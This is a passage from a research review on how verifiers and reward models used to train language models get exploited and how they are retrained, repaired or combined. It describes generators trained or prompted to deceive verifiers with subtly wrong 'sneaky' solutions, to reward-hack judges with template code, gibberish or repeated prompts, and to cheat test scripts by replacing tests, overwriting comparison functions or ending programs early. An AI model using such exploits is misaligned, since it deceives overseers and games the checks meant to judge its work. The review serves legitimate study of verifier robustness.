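Removing errors from a verifier can make training worse. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and the generators' accuracy levelled off early. They then used a verifier that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one, either too high or too low. It made fewer mistakes, but the generators ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the generators learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

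Li, Pandey and Chen compared two verifier repairs, which led to accuracies 38 points apart because they removed different errors. One repair removed a wrong answer that all 64 questions shared, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each question. At a lower learning rate the gap was smaller, but the first repair still led to higher accuracy, 98.7% compared with 90.9%. The reward during training was at least 97.3% of the maximum under both repairs, so it would not have revealed the difference.

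A judge's static accuracy partly predicts whether training against it improves the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the generator worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Above that level, the kind of error matters more than accuracy.

Tests with known exploits more closely measure the risk that a generator will exploit a verifier, but their results depend on which exploits are included. Li, Wu and Liu tried a pool of deceptive strings on several judges, including Omni-Judge and general-verifier. At least one string fooled Omni-Judge on more than 99% of competition maths problems, yet their small generator never found those strings, and its training did not collapse. General-verifier accepted none of the strings on the same problems, but all five training runs against it collapsed. When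 a solution broke off before reaching an answer, general-verifier generated the missing answer itself and approved it, and the pool contained no unfinished solutions.

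## Retraining a small verifier against a larger generator

A developer who retrains the verifier doesn't need a complete list of exploits in advance, because the generator produces them during training. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) reports the first large test of this approach on language models. The OpenAI team applied the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues had tried on single bits and small images, to school maths problems, using models from the GPT-4 family.

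As Hammond and Adam-Day note, Kirchner and colleagues were mainly concerned with legibility, meaning how easily a person can check a solution. They had found that the ordinary method of rewarding a generator only for correct final answers made it more accurate but less legible. The generator began solving each question several times over in one long response, and later in training its solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when they judged these solutions as when they judged less optimised ones. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a generator trained to convince a much weaker model would write solutions that a person in a hurry could also follow.

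### How a round works

The researchers started with the maths problems that Cobbe and colleagues had collected and added 100,000 synthetic ones from ChatGPT. They trained the generator on half of the training problems and the verifier on the other half. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the key. In the main runs, the verifier's pretraining had used a thousandth as much compute as the generator's.

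Each round begins with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong, and its loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(\text{correct}) - V(\text{wrong})\big)$$

where V is the verifier score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the correct solution scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. A small extra penalty keeps the scores centred on zero, since adding the same amount to both would not change the loss.

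The generator then trains against this verifier using PPO with a small KL penalty. Its prompt randomly assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. In both roles, it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions should be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt includes an instruction to introduce a subtle flaw without pointing it out.

Each new round starts both models from their original weights and changes only the verifier's training data. In round 0, the data consists of solutions from the untrained generator. In later rounds, the researchers replace some of these with solutions from all the earlier generators, in equal shares. Half of these replacements are correct and half are wrong. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so later verifiers see different examples but get no more training than earlier ones. Restarting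 from the original weights deals with the forgetting that Liang and colleagues described in GANs, because each new verifier learns from both old and recent exploits.

In the main runs, a round ended when the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful role's correct ones. Training ended when the sneaky role could no longer reach that point. Some other experiments used a fixed number of steps per round.

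### Three rewards for the generator

Kirchner and colleagues tried three ways of combining the verifier score with the correctness label. The one they found most effective first subtracts the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem, which leaves a relative score V′. The reward is then

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

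A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. The second reward prioritizes the role by giving a solution its verifier score if it fits the role and −2 otherwise, which was lower than nearly all verifier scores in practice. The third reward is the verifier score alone, with no roles.

Suppose the generator writes four solutions in the sneaky role, with scores that average zero. The scores here are invented.

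| Solution | Verifier score | Persuasion first | Role first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, persuasive | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, persuasive | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, unpersuasive | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct, unpersuasive | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

The first two rewards differ in how they rank the middle two solutions. Under the role-first reward, a clumsy wrong solution beats a persuasive correct one, so the generator can improve its reward quickly just by being wrong. Under the persuasion-first reward, it has to stay persuasive while it learns to be wrong. (A correct solution can still fall below −1 if its score is more than 1 point above average.)

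The role-first reward fits the theory better than the persuasion-first reward. Kirchner and colleagues' version of the theorem about verifiers that commit first requires any solution that fits the role to earn more than any that doesn't. The persuasion-first reward breaks that condition, but it worked better in training. With the role-first reward, the sneaky role needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number didn't begin to rise until round 5.

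The researchers suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles too early. Nearly all helpful solutions are correct and nearly all sneaky ones are wrong, so a verifier can lower its loss by recognising which role wrote a solution, without checking the maths. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell the roles apart and measured its area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. With the persuasion-first reward, the area came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. With the role-first reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. Anil and colleagues had attacked their frozen verifiers to rule out this kind of shortcut.

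### What changed between rounds

With the persuasion-first reward, the sneaky role still exploited the verifier. In the first few rounds, it eventually learned to write wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful role's correct ones, but it needed more steps to do so in each later round.

The flaws also became harder to see. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In round 3, the sneaky role multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly calculated from that age that her father was 75. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, as one would expect if a single bad step sat among sound ones.

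The rising number of steps is ambiguous evidence about the verifier, because one model plays both roles and learning to be helpful may interfere with learning to be sneaky. The helpful role's accuracy also dropped at the end of each round, possibly for the same reason. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new generators on only the sneaky task, using all three rewards, and used them to attack the verifiers from each round. With the two role-based rewards, an attack succeeded when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and those solutions scored as high on average as the helpful role's correct ones. With the score-only reward, it succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

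From round 1 onwards, verifiers with a hundredth of the generator's compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps. The attackers with the persuasion-first and score-only rewards could exploit verifiers with a thousandth of the generator's compute until round 4. Across verifier sizes, attacks took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

The researchers also tested the verifiers with best-of-n sampling. They took equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to each problem, up to 2,560 in total, and checked whether the solution with the highest verifier score was correct. It was correct more often in later rounds. But each verifier scored solutions from its own round's generator, so part of the improvement may come from solutions that had become easier to judge.

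### What "more robust" means here

In these experiments, a generator needed more training to exploit a later verifier. The experiments covered three attacks and ended at 8,000 steps, so an attack that would have succeeded at step 9,000 counts as a failure. The verifiers return scores without a cut-off for acceptance, so the experiments don't measure a false-positive rate. Even when an attack failed on average, some wrong solutions may have scored higher than many correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete" and say that a fuller evaluation would include standard attacks from adversarial robustness research, such as ones that use the verifier's internal parameters.

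Prompting a model to deceive, without training it to, is an even weaker attack. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to graduate-level science questions and instructed it to argue for wrong ones. An untrained verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. The paper notes that these rates cover only the two strategies tested. They are also weak evidence of how the verifier would perform against a model trained to deceive.

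Results with the score-only reward give another reason not to generalise from one attack. Kirchner and colleagues also used this reward in a full co-training scheme. The scheme is closer to how developers normally train against a learned verifier, because the generator's reward contains no correctness label. In each round, they trained the generator until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added correct and wrong solutions from all its checkpoints to the verifier's training data. The generator generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, which suggests that the verifiers had become harder to exploit with the score-only reward. But their robustness to attacks using the two role-based rewards increased only some of the time.

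All three schemes also relied on correctness labels throughout. The labels were used to train the verifier and, in the two schemes with roles, to determine whether the generator earned a positive reward for a persuasive solution. A developer with an answer key for every problem can reward correct answers directly, which produced higher accuracy in this experiment. Kirchner and colleagues tested their verifiers only on school maths problems with an answer key, though they expect that training on many subjects could help a verifier work on new ones.

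The labels covered only the final answer, as in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers with invalid reasoning are common in grade-school maths, even when nothing in training rewards deception, and more common on harder problems. A verifier trained on final-answer labels could therefore reject every wrong answer and still approve many solutions with invalid reasoning.

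### Verifiers that are too small or too large

The training loop worked similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the generator's compute. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the generator's compute, training became unstable and the generator's solutions degenerated. One generator, asked for the age of Shawna's father, wrote several sentences about introducing "useful notations" and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars". When the verifier was as large as the generator, accuracy was high, but the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round and the solutions were hard to follow.

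Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the maths, whatever examples it trains on. A verifier of equal size may fail because the generator resembles it closely enough to anticipate its mistakes. No experiment directly supports either explanation. The researchers tuned the mixture of old and new solutions only for the verifier with a thousandth of the compute and reused that mixture for the others, and they say poor settings could have caused the failures.

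The failure at equal size matters for developers who want to use one strong model to check another. Gao and colleagues found that larger fixed verifiers were harder to exploit, and in Kirchner and colleagues' attacks, a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's compute was harder to exploit than one with a thousandth. If their explanation for the largest verifier is right, the advantage of size eventually reverses under co-training, because the generator can predict a larger verifier's errors.

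### Tests with people

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could check the solutions by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage of training, in random order. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, as well as problems for which the generator's 128 samples were all correct or all wrong, which left 15,983 judgements.

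The contractors judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been with the untrained generator's solutions, and the trained generator solved many more problems. Co-training therefore preserved legibility without improving it. The time limit was an imperfect stand-in for problems that are too hard for people to check. Someone with 45 seconds to check a school problem may miss an error that they would find in five minutes, but someone who doesn't understand a research-level proof may not find the error even with more time.

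This test didn't include sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues report that people found these harder to judge in later rounds, but the evidence comes from an earlier pilot study with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results, and the researchers warn that the study was potentially flawed. The pilot is the basis for the claim that exploits which fool a small verifier also fool people, and for the finding that training on the verifier score alone did not improve legibility.

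### The accuracy cost of checkable solutions

In its helpful role, the generator was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. OpenAI puts the helpful role's improvement at half the other generator's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, read the published results as about 60% accuracy compared with 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think their measurement may exaggerate it, because the generator had to use the same text to work out the answer and to present it. They propose letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to rewrite the solution clearly.

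Kim and Lee first trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correct answers and then froze it. A second copy of the same model, the translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions for a verifier based on Qwen2-1.5B. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer and is given the correct one to avoid. As in the original game, the verifier and translator restart from their original parameters in each round, and the verifier trains on outputs from all rounds so far. Each round has twice the weight of the one before, so the latest supplies at least half of the examples.

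After eight rounds, the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Re-run of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator barely reduced accuracy, as expected, since it is rewarded for copying the answer. The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% is less informative. Kim and Lee's version of the original game used different models and a different reinforcement-learning method from Kirchner and colleagues', gave the sneaky role the correct answer, and stopped at round 4 because the sneaky role could no longer catch up. Its generator also could not reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of the low accuracy.

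It is also unclear how easy the translations are to check. The sneaky role needed more steps in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not run a human test, and they judge legibility from sample outputs. In one sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The faithful translation from round 8 calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then answers 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translation has the same steps and answers 126. The faithful translation is shorter than the one from round 0, but a reader has to do the missing addition to know whether the faithful or the sneaky answer is right.

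The solver is wrong on 43% of the test problems, and on those the faithful translator has to present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee's reward is meant to discourage it from making those answers persuasive. When the solver's answer is wrong, a translation that scores above the average of its group of four gets a penalty equal to its normalised score, which cannot exceed about 1.73. But a translation that scores below average gets a fixed penalty of 2, so the reward as published still favours a somewhat persuasive version of a wrong answer over an unpersuasive one.

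Accurate models that weren't trained for legibility can also be hard for weaker models to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models. They gave small models the beginning of each trace and recorded how often the small models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to produce traces that helped less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81%, but ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped. Kimi K2 Thinking's traces helped the most, and its accuracy was the third highest at 70%, so a model can be both fairly accurate and easy to follow.

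The difference also appeared when small models judged whether maths traces were correct. On naturally occurring errors, their F1 score, which falls if they miss errors or raise false alarms, was 0.80 for traces from Kimi K2 Thinking and 0.47 for traces from GPT-OSS-120B. On graduate-level science questions, traces that helped more were no easier to judge once the researchers accounted for length, perhaps because the small models lacked the necessary facts. Roytburg and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any to be more legible, so they don't know whether such training would make errors easier to catch.

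## Other methods of retraining or repairing the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues took correctness labels from an answer key, which developers who need a learned verifier often lack. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 get corrections from other sources, such as rule-based programs, a second reward model or further checking by the verifier itself. The source limits which errors a method can correct, because the verifier can't learn from a false positive that the source misses.

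### Rule-based checks and outside validators

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the verifier at every training step. The verifier, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and gives a response a score between 0 and 1, based on the maths question and the reference answer. The corrections come from Math-Verify, a rule-based program that compares a response's final answer with the reference. Math-Verify's acceptances are much more reliable than its rejections. On 1,098 labelled responses, it accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. But 28% of the responses it rejected were also correct, and it accepted only 63% of all the correct responses.

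In each step, the generator writes 16 responses to a question, VerifyRM scores them, and GRPO updates the generator. An assistant model, a copy of the model that training started from, then takes a random response that Math-Verify accepts and rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again. VerifyRM then trains to score the original above the rewrite, using the same kind of pairwise loss as Kirchner and colleagues. If a question yields no valid pair, VerifyRM skips it.

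The researchers compared this method with training on Math-Verify's verdicts alone and with training against a fixed copy of VerifyRM. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, retrained | 58.0% | 42.7% |

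(For Qwen, the paper prints averages of 54.9% before training and 38.9% with the fixed verifier, but the five scores in each row average to the figures shown here.)

With the fixed verifier, the reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while accuracy collapsed, whereas the reward stayed around 0.5 with the retrained verifier. Retraining thus prevented a severe case of exploitation. But training with Math-Verify alone also avoided the collapse and ended only half a point behind the run with the retrained verifier, so a developer who has a program like Math-Verify gains little from adding the learned verifier.

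It's also unclear why the retraining worked. Cooper's wrong examples are rewritten correct responses, not outputs that a generator wrote to fool the verifier, so they would not include an exploit such as a lone brace. The correct examples do come from the current generator, and Hong and colleagues suggest that continual updates change the verifier's decisions before the generator can exploit a flaw. VerifyRM's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout, which shows that the updates did not make it less accurate on ordinary responses, but such benchmarks are a poor way to detect exploitation.

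Cooper would fail if many of its labels were wrong. Its "wrong" labels are less reliable than its "correct" ones, because a rejection by Math-Verify is weak evidence that a rewritten answer is wrong. If the assistant only changed the format of a correct answer, Math-Verify might reject it, and the verifier would learn to reject correct answers in that format.

Some tasks have too many requirements for a single reference answer. A short biography can contain 25 or more factual claims, and checking each of them for every output takes many calls to a fact-checking tool. *RLAC* (2025) trains a second language model, the critic, to choose which one to check. An output is correct only if it meets every criterion, so a single failed criterion is enough to reject it. The method expresses this as a game:

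$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s, a, c)\right]$$

Here, s is the prompt, a is the generator's output, and c is the criterion the critic proposes. R is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

For each output, the critic selects one claim that is probably false or, for a program, one test that the program will probably fail. An outside validator checks only that claim or test. If the output fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it passes, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0. Both models then train on pairs, with the generator learning to prefer outputs that passed over outputs that failed, and the critic learning to prefer claims or tests that exposed a real error. Because the validator decides whether an output passes, the generator can't get a reward by making the critic accept a false claim. It can only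 benefit from errors that the critic fails to select or that the validator misses.

The criterion matters because most claims are true. If 3 of a biography's 27 claims are false and the critic picks one at random, the biography passes 89% of the time.

*RLAC* raised the share of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 76,800 checks. A method that checks every claim reached 86.7% with 438,949 checks, and training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. On several programming benchmarks, a generator trained with the critic averaged 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for one trained on a full set of tests. Training with the critic took 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million, partly because it used about a tenth as many problems.

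The critic also needed continued training. In the programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator solved 92.1% of problems on one benchmark with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one. In the biography experiment with the smaller Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct claims (82.5% against 81.7%), but only because the generator made fewer claims. The generator averaged 17.8 correct claims per biography with the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

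The biography results rely on the same tool, FactScore, to validate claims during training and to measure the final share of correct claims, a weakness that more data would not fix. If the generator had learned to write false claims that FactScore accepts, both the reward and the reported result would have gone up.

### Disagreement between reward models

Open-ended answers often can't be checked against an answer key or with a fact-checking tool. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects a reward model by comparing it with a second one. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model, the adversary, to write responses that the reward model being repaired scores high and the second scores low.

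They rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary's reward for response y to prompt x is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

T(x) is the average score that the first model gives to responses the generator produced for the prompt before this training. C is meant to be large enough that a response scoring below T(x) always earns less than one scoring above it. The weight λ is 8, 10 or 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than a high score from the first.

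Without that weight, the adversary could earn a high reward from good responses. Suppose the two models score one response 5 and 1, and another 1 and −2. The first response has the larger difference, 4 versus 3, but both models rate it above average. With λ = 10, the first earns −5 and the second earns 21. In a test with a gold reward model, removing the unequal weights cut the share of successful attacks from 93% to 16%.

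The researchers then keep a response from the adversary only if the first model scores it above T(x) and the weighted difference R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its mean for ordinary responses. If those differences follow a bell curve, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses would exceed that second threshold. This filter matters because small disagreements contain almost no information about quality. The difference had a correlation of −0.05 with the gold model's score among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the adversary's.

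For retraining, they pair each remaining response with an ordinary one that the first model scores above average, and label the ordinary one as better without anyone reading either response. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

The adversary found flaws in three large reward models. It got high scores from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by repeating the prompt, from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B by inserting gibberish into a long response, and from Nemotron-4-340B by leaving out punctuation. Human annotators judged its response worse than the alternative in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs, respectively. A prompted judge, Llama 405B, did so in only 24% of the pairs for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. The researchers warn that these responses may also fool such judges.

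The retraining experiments used smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. On real preference data, a generator trained against a repaired model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary model. In the test with the gold model, the repair raised the generator's best score only slightly and mainly delayed the decline. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, and ordinary training took 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to the adversary's responses being too similar to one another.

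Adv-RM can't correct an error that both reward models share, as the researchers acknowledge. It can also introduce new errors. If the first model correctly gives an unusual response a high score and the second doesn't, the method labels the response as bad. In about a fifth of the pairs for the 340-billion-parameter model, annotators did not find the adversary's response worse. Retraining on such pairs could teach a reward model to penalise good but unusual answers. The attack stopped working after two rounds, but this is limited evidence of robustness because a different kind of adversary might still succeed.

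### Further checking by the verifier itself

A mathematical proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a key, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) alternates between training a model to verify proofs and training it to write them. The researchers use the verifier to train the generator, which learns to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the generator's proofs become harder to verify, the researchers use more verification compute to label them without human annotation, and then train the verifier on those labels.

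The method also checks the verifier's criticisms, a step called meta-verification. Suppose a proof has a gap in line nine, but the verifier rejects it for a division by zero in line four that doesn't exist. The verdict is still correct, so a verifier rewarded only for its verdicts could learn to invent problems. A generator that acted on these criticisms would change steps that were already sound. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports that meta-verification greatly reduces invented criticisms.

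Using more compute on each proof can correct only some errors. Suppose a verifier misses a gap in 30% of independent readings. A majority of nine readings would miss it about 10% of the time, so the majority vote could be a better training label than a single reading. But if the verifier misses the gap in 70% of readings, the majority would miss it about 90% of the time, and training on the vote would make the error more common. Requiring only one confirmed criticism instead of a majority would help with gaps the verifier sometimes catches. It wouldn't help with gaps the verifier never catches, and neither would meta-verification, because there would be no criticism to check.

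The paper reports strong performance on competition mathematics, which shows that the alternation can produce a capable generator. Showing that it also made the verifier harder to exploit would require measuring how many wrong proofs each version of the verifier accepted from a generator trained against it.

### How joint training can go wrong

Retraining can also change what the generator writes in unwanted ways. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a single model to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. For each problem, the model writes four solutions, and unit tests determine which are correct. These results reward the model as a generator. The researchers then form pairs of solutions, and the model scores both members of each pair for correctness. Its reward as a verifier is

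$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

where vᵢ is the model's score for a solution, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and yᵢ is 1 if the solution passed every test and 0 if it didn't. The term 𝟙(…) is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, its reward is 0.9. If it gives both 0.5, it gets nothing.

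The researchers added the 0.2 threshold because, without it, the model learned to give every solution a score near 0.5. Suppose the model can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and each is equally likely. Without the threshold, every score earns 0.5 on average, and a score of 0.5 earns that amount every time, so the reward doesn't favor scores near 0 or 1. With the threshold, a score of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average, but a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

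A second failure affected the generator. If the verifier trained on pairs of wrong solutions, the model could drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong programs. Such programs are easy to judge, so the model earns almost the full verification reward by scoring them near zero. They earn it no reward as a generator, but it would lose little on problems it can rarely solve. Unlike in the earlier cases of empty outputs, the verdicts are correct, so the verifier's false-positive rate would not reveal the problem.

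Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution, so two empty programs earn no verification reward. They don't report how often either failure occurred without these rules. The pairing rule also means that the verifier isn't trained on problems for which every sampled solution is wrong. Those are the hardest problems, where a false positive can receive the largest advantage.

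With both rules in place, joint training improved the generator. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps and compared it with a copy trained only to write programs, allowing each the same number of outputs per problem. On three sets of programming problems, the jointly trained model solved 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points more of the problems on its first attempt. It also did better than a model whose verification training used solutions written before training began, which supports keeping the verifier's examples up to date. But the generator's own reward came from unit tests, so fooling the verifier would not have increased it, and the experiment didn't test whether the verifier would withstand exploitation.

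### Repairing specific flaws

Developers who discover an exploit can also repair the verifier instead of retraining it. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gaia2* for a verifier that checks AI agents carrying out tasks on a simulated phone. The verifier compares the agent's actions with the correct actions that people wrote down for each task, such as which email to send to whom. It requires an exact match for items such as an email's identifier and uses a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare free text.

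When the researchers used an early version of the judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, an agent learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the only action that counts is sending the user a message with the answer. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent replied with a long string of nested template code that named nobody, and the judge accepted it. The code in such messages became more complex during training.

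The researchers added a second, task-independent judgement of the message's style. They report that it stopped this exploit and prevented further reward hacking in later experiments, but they give no figures. A style check should block any answer that looks like code, so it covers more than a rule against one string. It would not block a wrong answer written in ordinary prose.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 human-labelled agent runs. 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. When they gave the same language model all the actions and criteria at once and asked for a verdict, only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. Breaking the task into exact comparisons and narrow judgements therefore helped a lot. But, as with VerifyRM, accuracy on a fixed set of examples doesn't rule out exploitation.

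*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates finding and repairing flaws in verifiers. It tests whether a weaker model can make verifiers harder for stronger models to cheat. The verifiers are programs, such as test scripts for command-line tasks, so the results apply to learned verifiers only by analogy.

The repair method first moves the verifier into a separate workspace and copies in only the files that the agent was supposed to produce, so the agent can't alter the verifier. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, then tries to get full marks without doing the task. It can read the verifier's source code, which partly makes up for its weakness. When it succeeds, the same model, acting as a fixer, proposes a patch. The patch passes only if a review confirms that it hasn't changed what the task requires, every stored legitimate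 solution still passes, and a fresh attempt at the task, made without seeing the verifier, succeeds. The next attack targets the patched version.

In one task, where the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, the verifier needed more than one patch. The attacker first replaced the tests, so the fixer excluded them from the copied files. The attacker then disabled a function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, the attacker invented answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests and ended the program early.

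The researchers then had three stronger models attack the repaired verifiers on 102 command-line tasks. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, the most successful attacker, as shares of all attempts.

| Verifier | Attack without help | With known exploits as hints | With the verifier's source code | Legitimate attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
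| Separate workspace | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 repair rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 15 repair rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The repairs helped a lot against attackers who couldn't see the verifier, but much less against attackers with its source code, where most of the gain came in the first two rounds. After 15 rounds, the other two models still succeeded in 40% and 49% of attempts with the source code. A generator in reinforcement learning can't usually read its verifier, but it can make many thousands of attempts and learn from each reward. These attackers were prompted to cheat rather than trained to. Zeng and colleagues leave using repaired verifiers in training to future work.

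Alternating between attacks and repairs worked better than collecting many attacks on one version and repairing it once. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks before making a single repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts with the source code, compared with 63.1% for the repeated method. Both figures come from patches that had passed the checks. Removing the checks from the repeated method lowered Opus 5's success rate further, to 57.5%, but the share of legitimate attempts that passed fell to 71.2%. A verifier can always reduce its false positives by rejecting more, so anyone repairing a learned verifier would also need to test it on correct outputs.

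### Whether any method worked without outside information

None of these seven methods has been shown to make a verifier more reliable without correctness information from outside the generator and verifier. Most of them clearly get that information from reference answers, unit tests, a fact-checking tool, or actions and solutions that someone had already confirmed. Adv-RM and DeepSeekMath-V2 come closest to doing without it.

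Adv-RM needs no new labels, but it corrects the first reward model using outside information from a second, whose training included quality judgements from people or from the gold model. It also assumes that a response is bad when the two reward models disagree extremely about it, which the researchers had to check with a gold model and human annotators.

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses its own verifier to label difficult proofs. These labels can add information if the verifier is more accurate with more compute than in a single reading. A difficult proof that the verifier accepts in every reading is labeled "correct" even if it is wrong. The published competition results don't show how many such proofs there were.

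Only *RLAC* tested what happens when the outside information is removed. It replaced the validator's verdicts with random labels while the generator and critic continued to train. The share of correct claims fell slightly, from 61.9% before training to 60.7%, whereas with real verdicts it rose to 81.7%. Competition between a generator and a critic was therefore not enough to improve accuracy in this task. The test doesn't show how accurate the labels have to be, because labels from a fallible model would usually be right more often than chance.

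## Whether several verifiers catch what one misses

An answer that fools one verifier may not fool another, so developers can score each output with an ensemble of verifiers and combine the scores into one reward. This helps only if the verifiers make different mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models to find new training examples. An ensemble instead uses the extra verifiers while the generator trains, and developers don't have to retrain any of them.

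### Rules for combining scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k that k verifiers give an output:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

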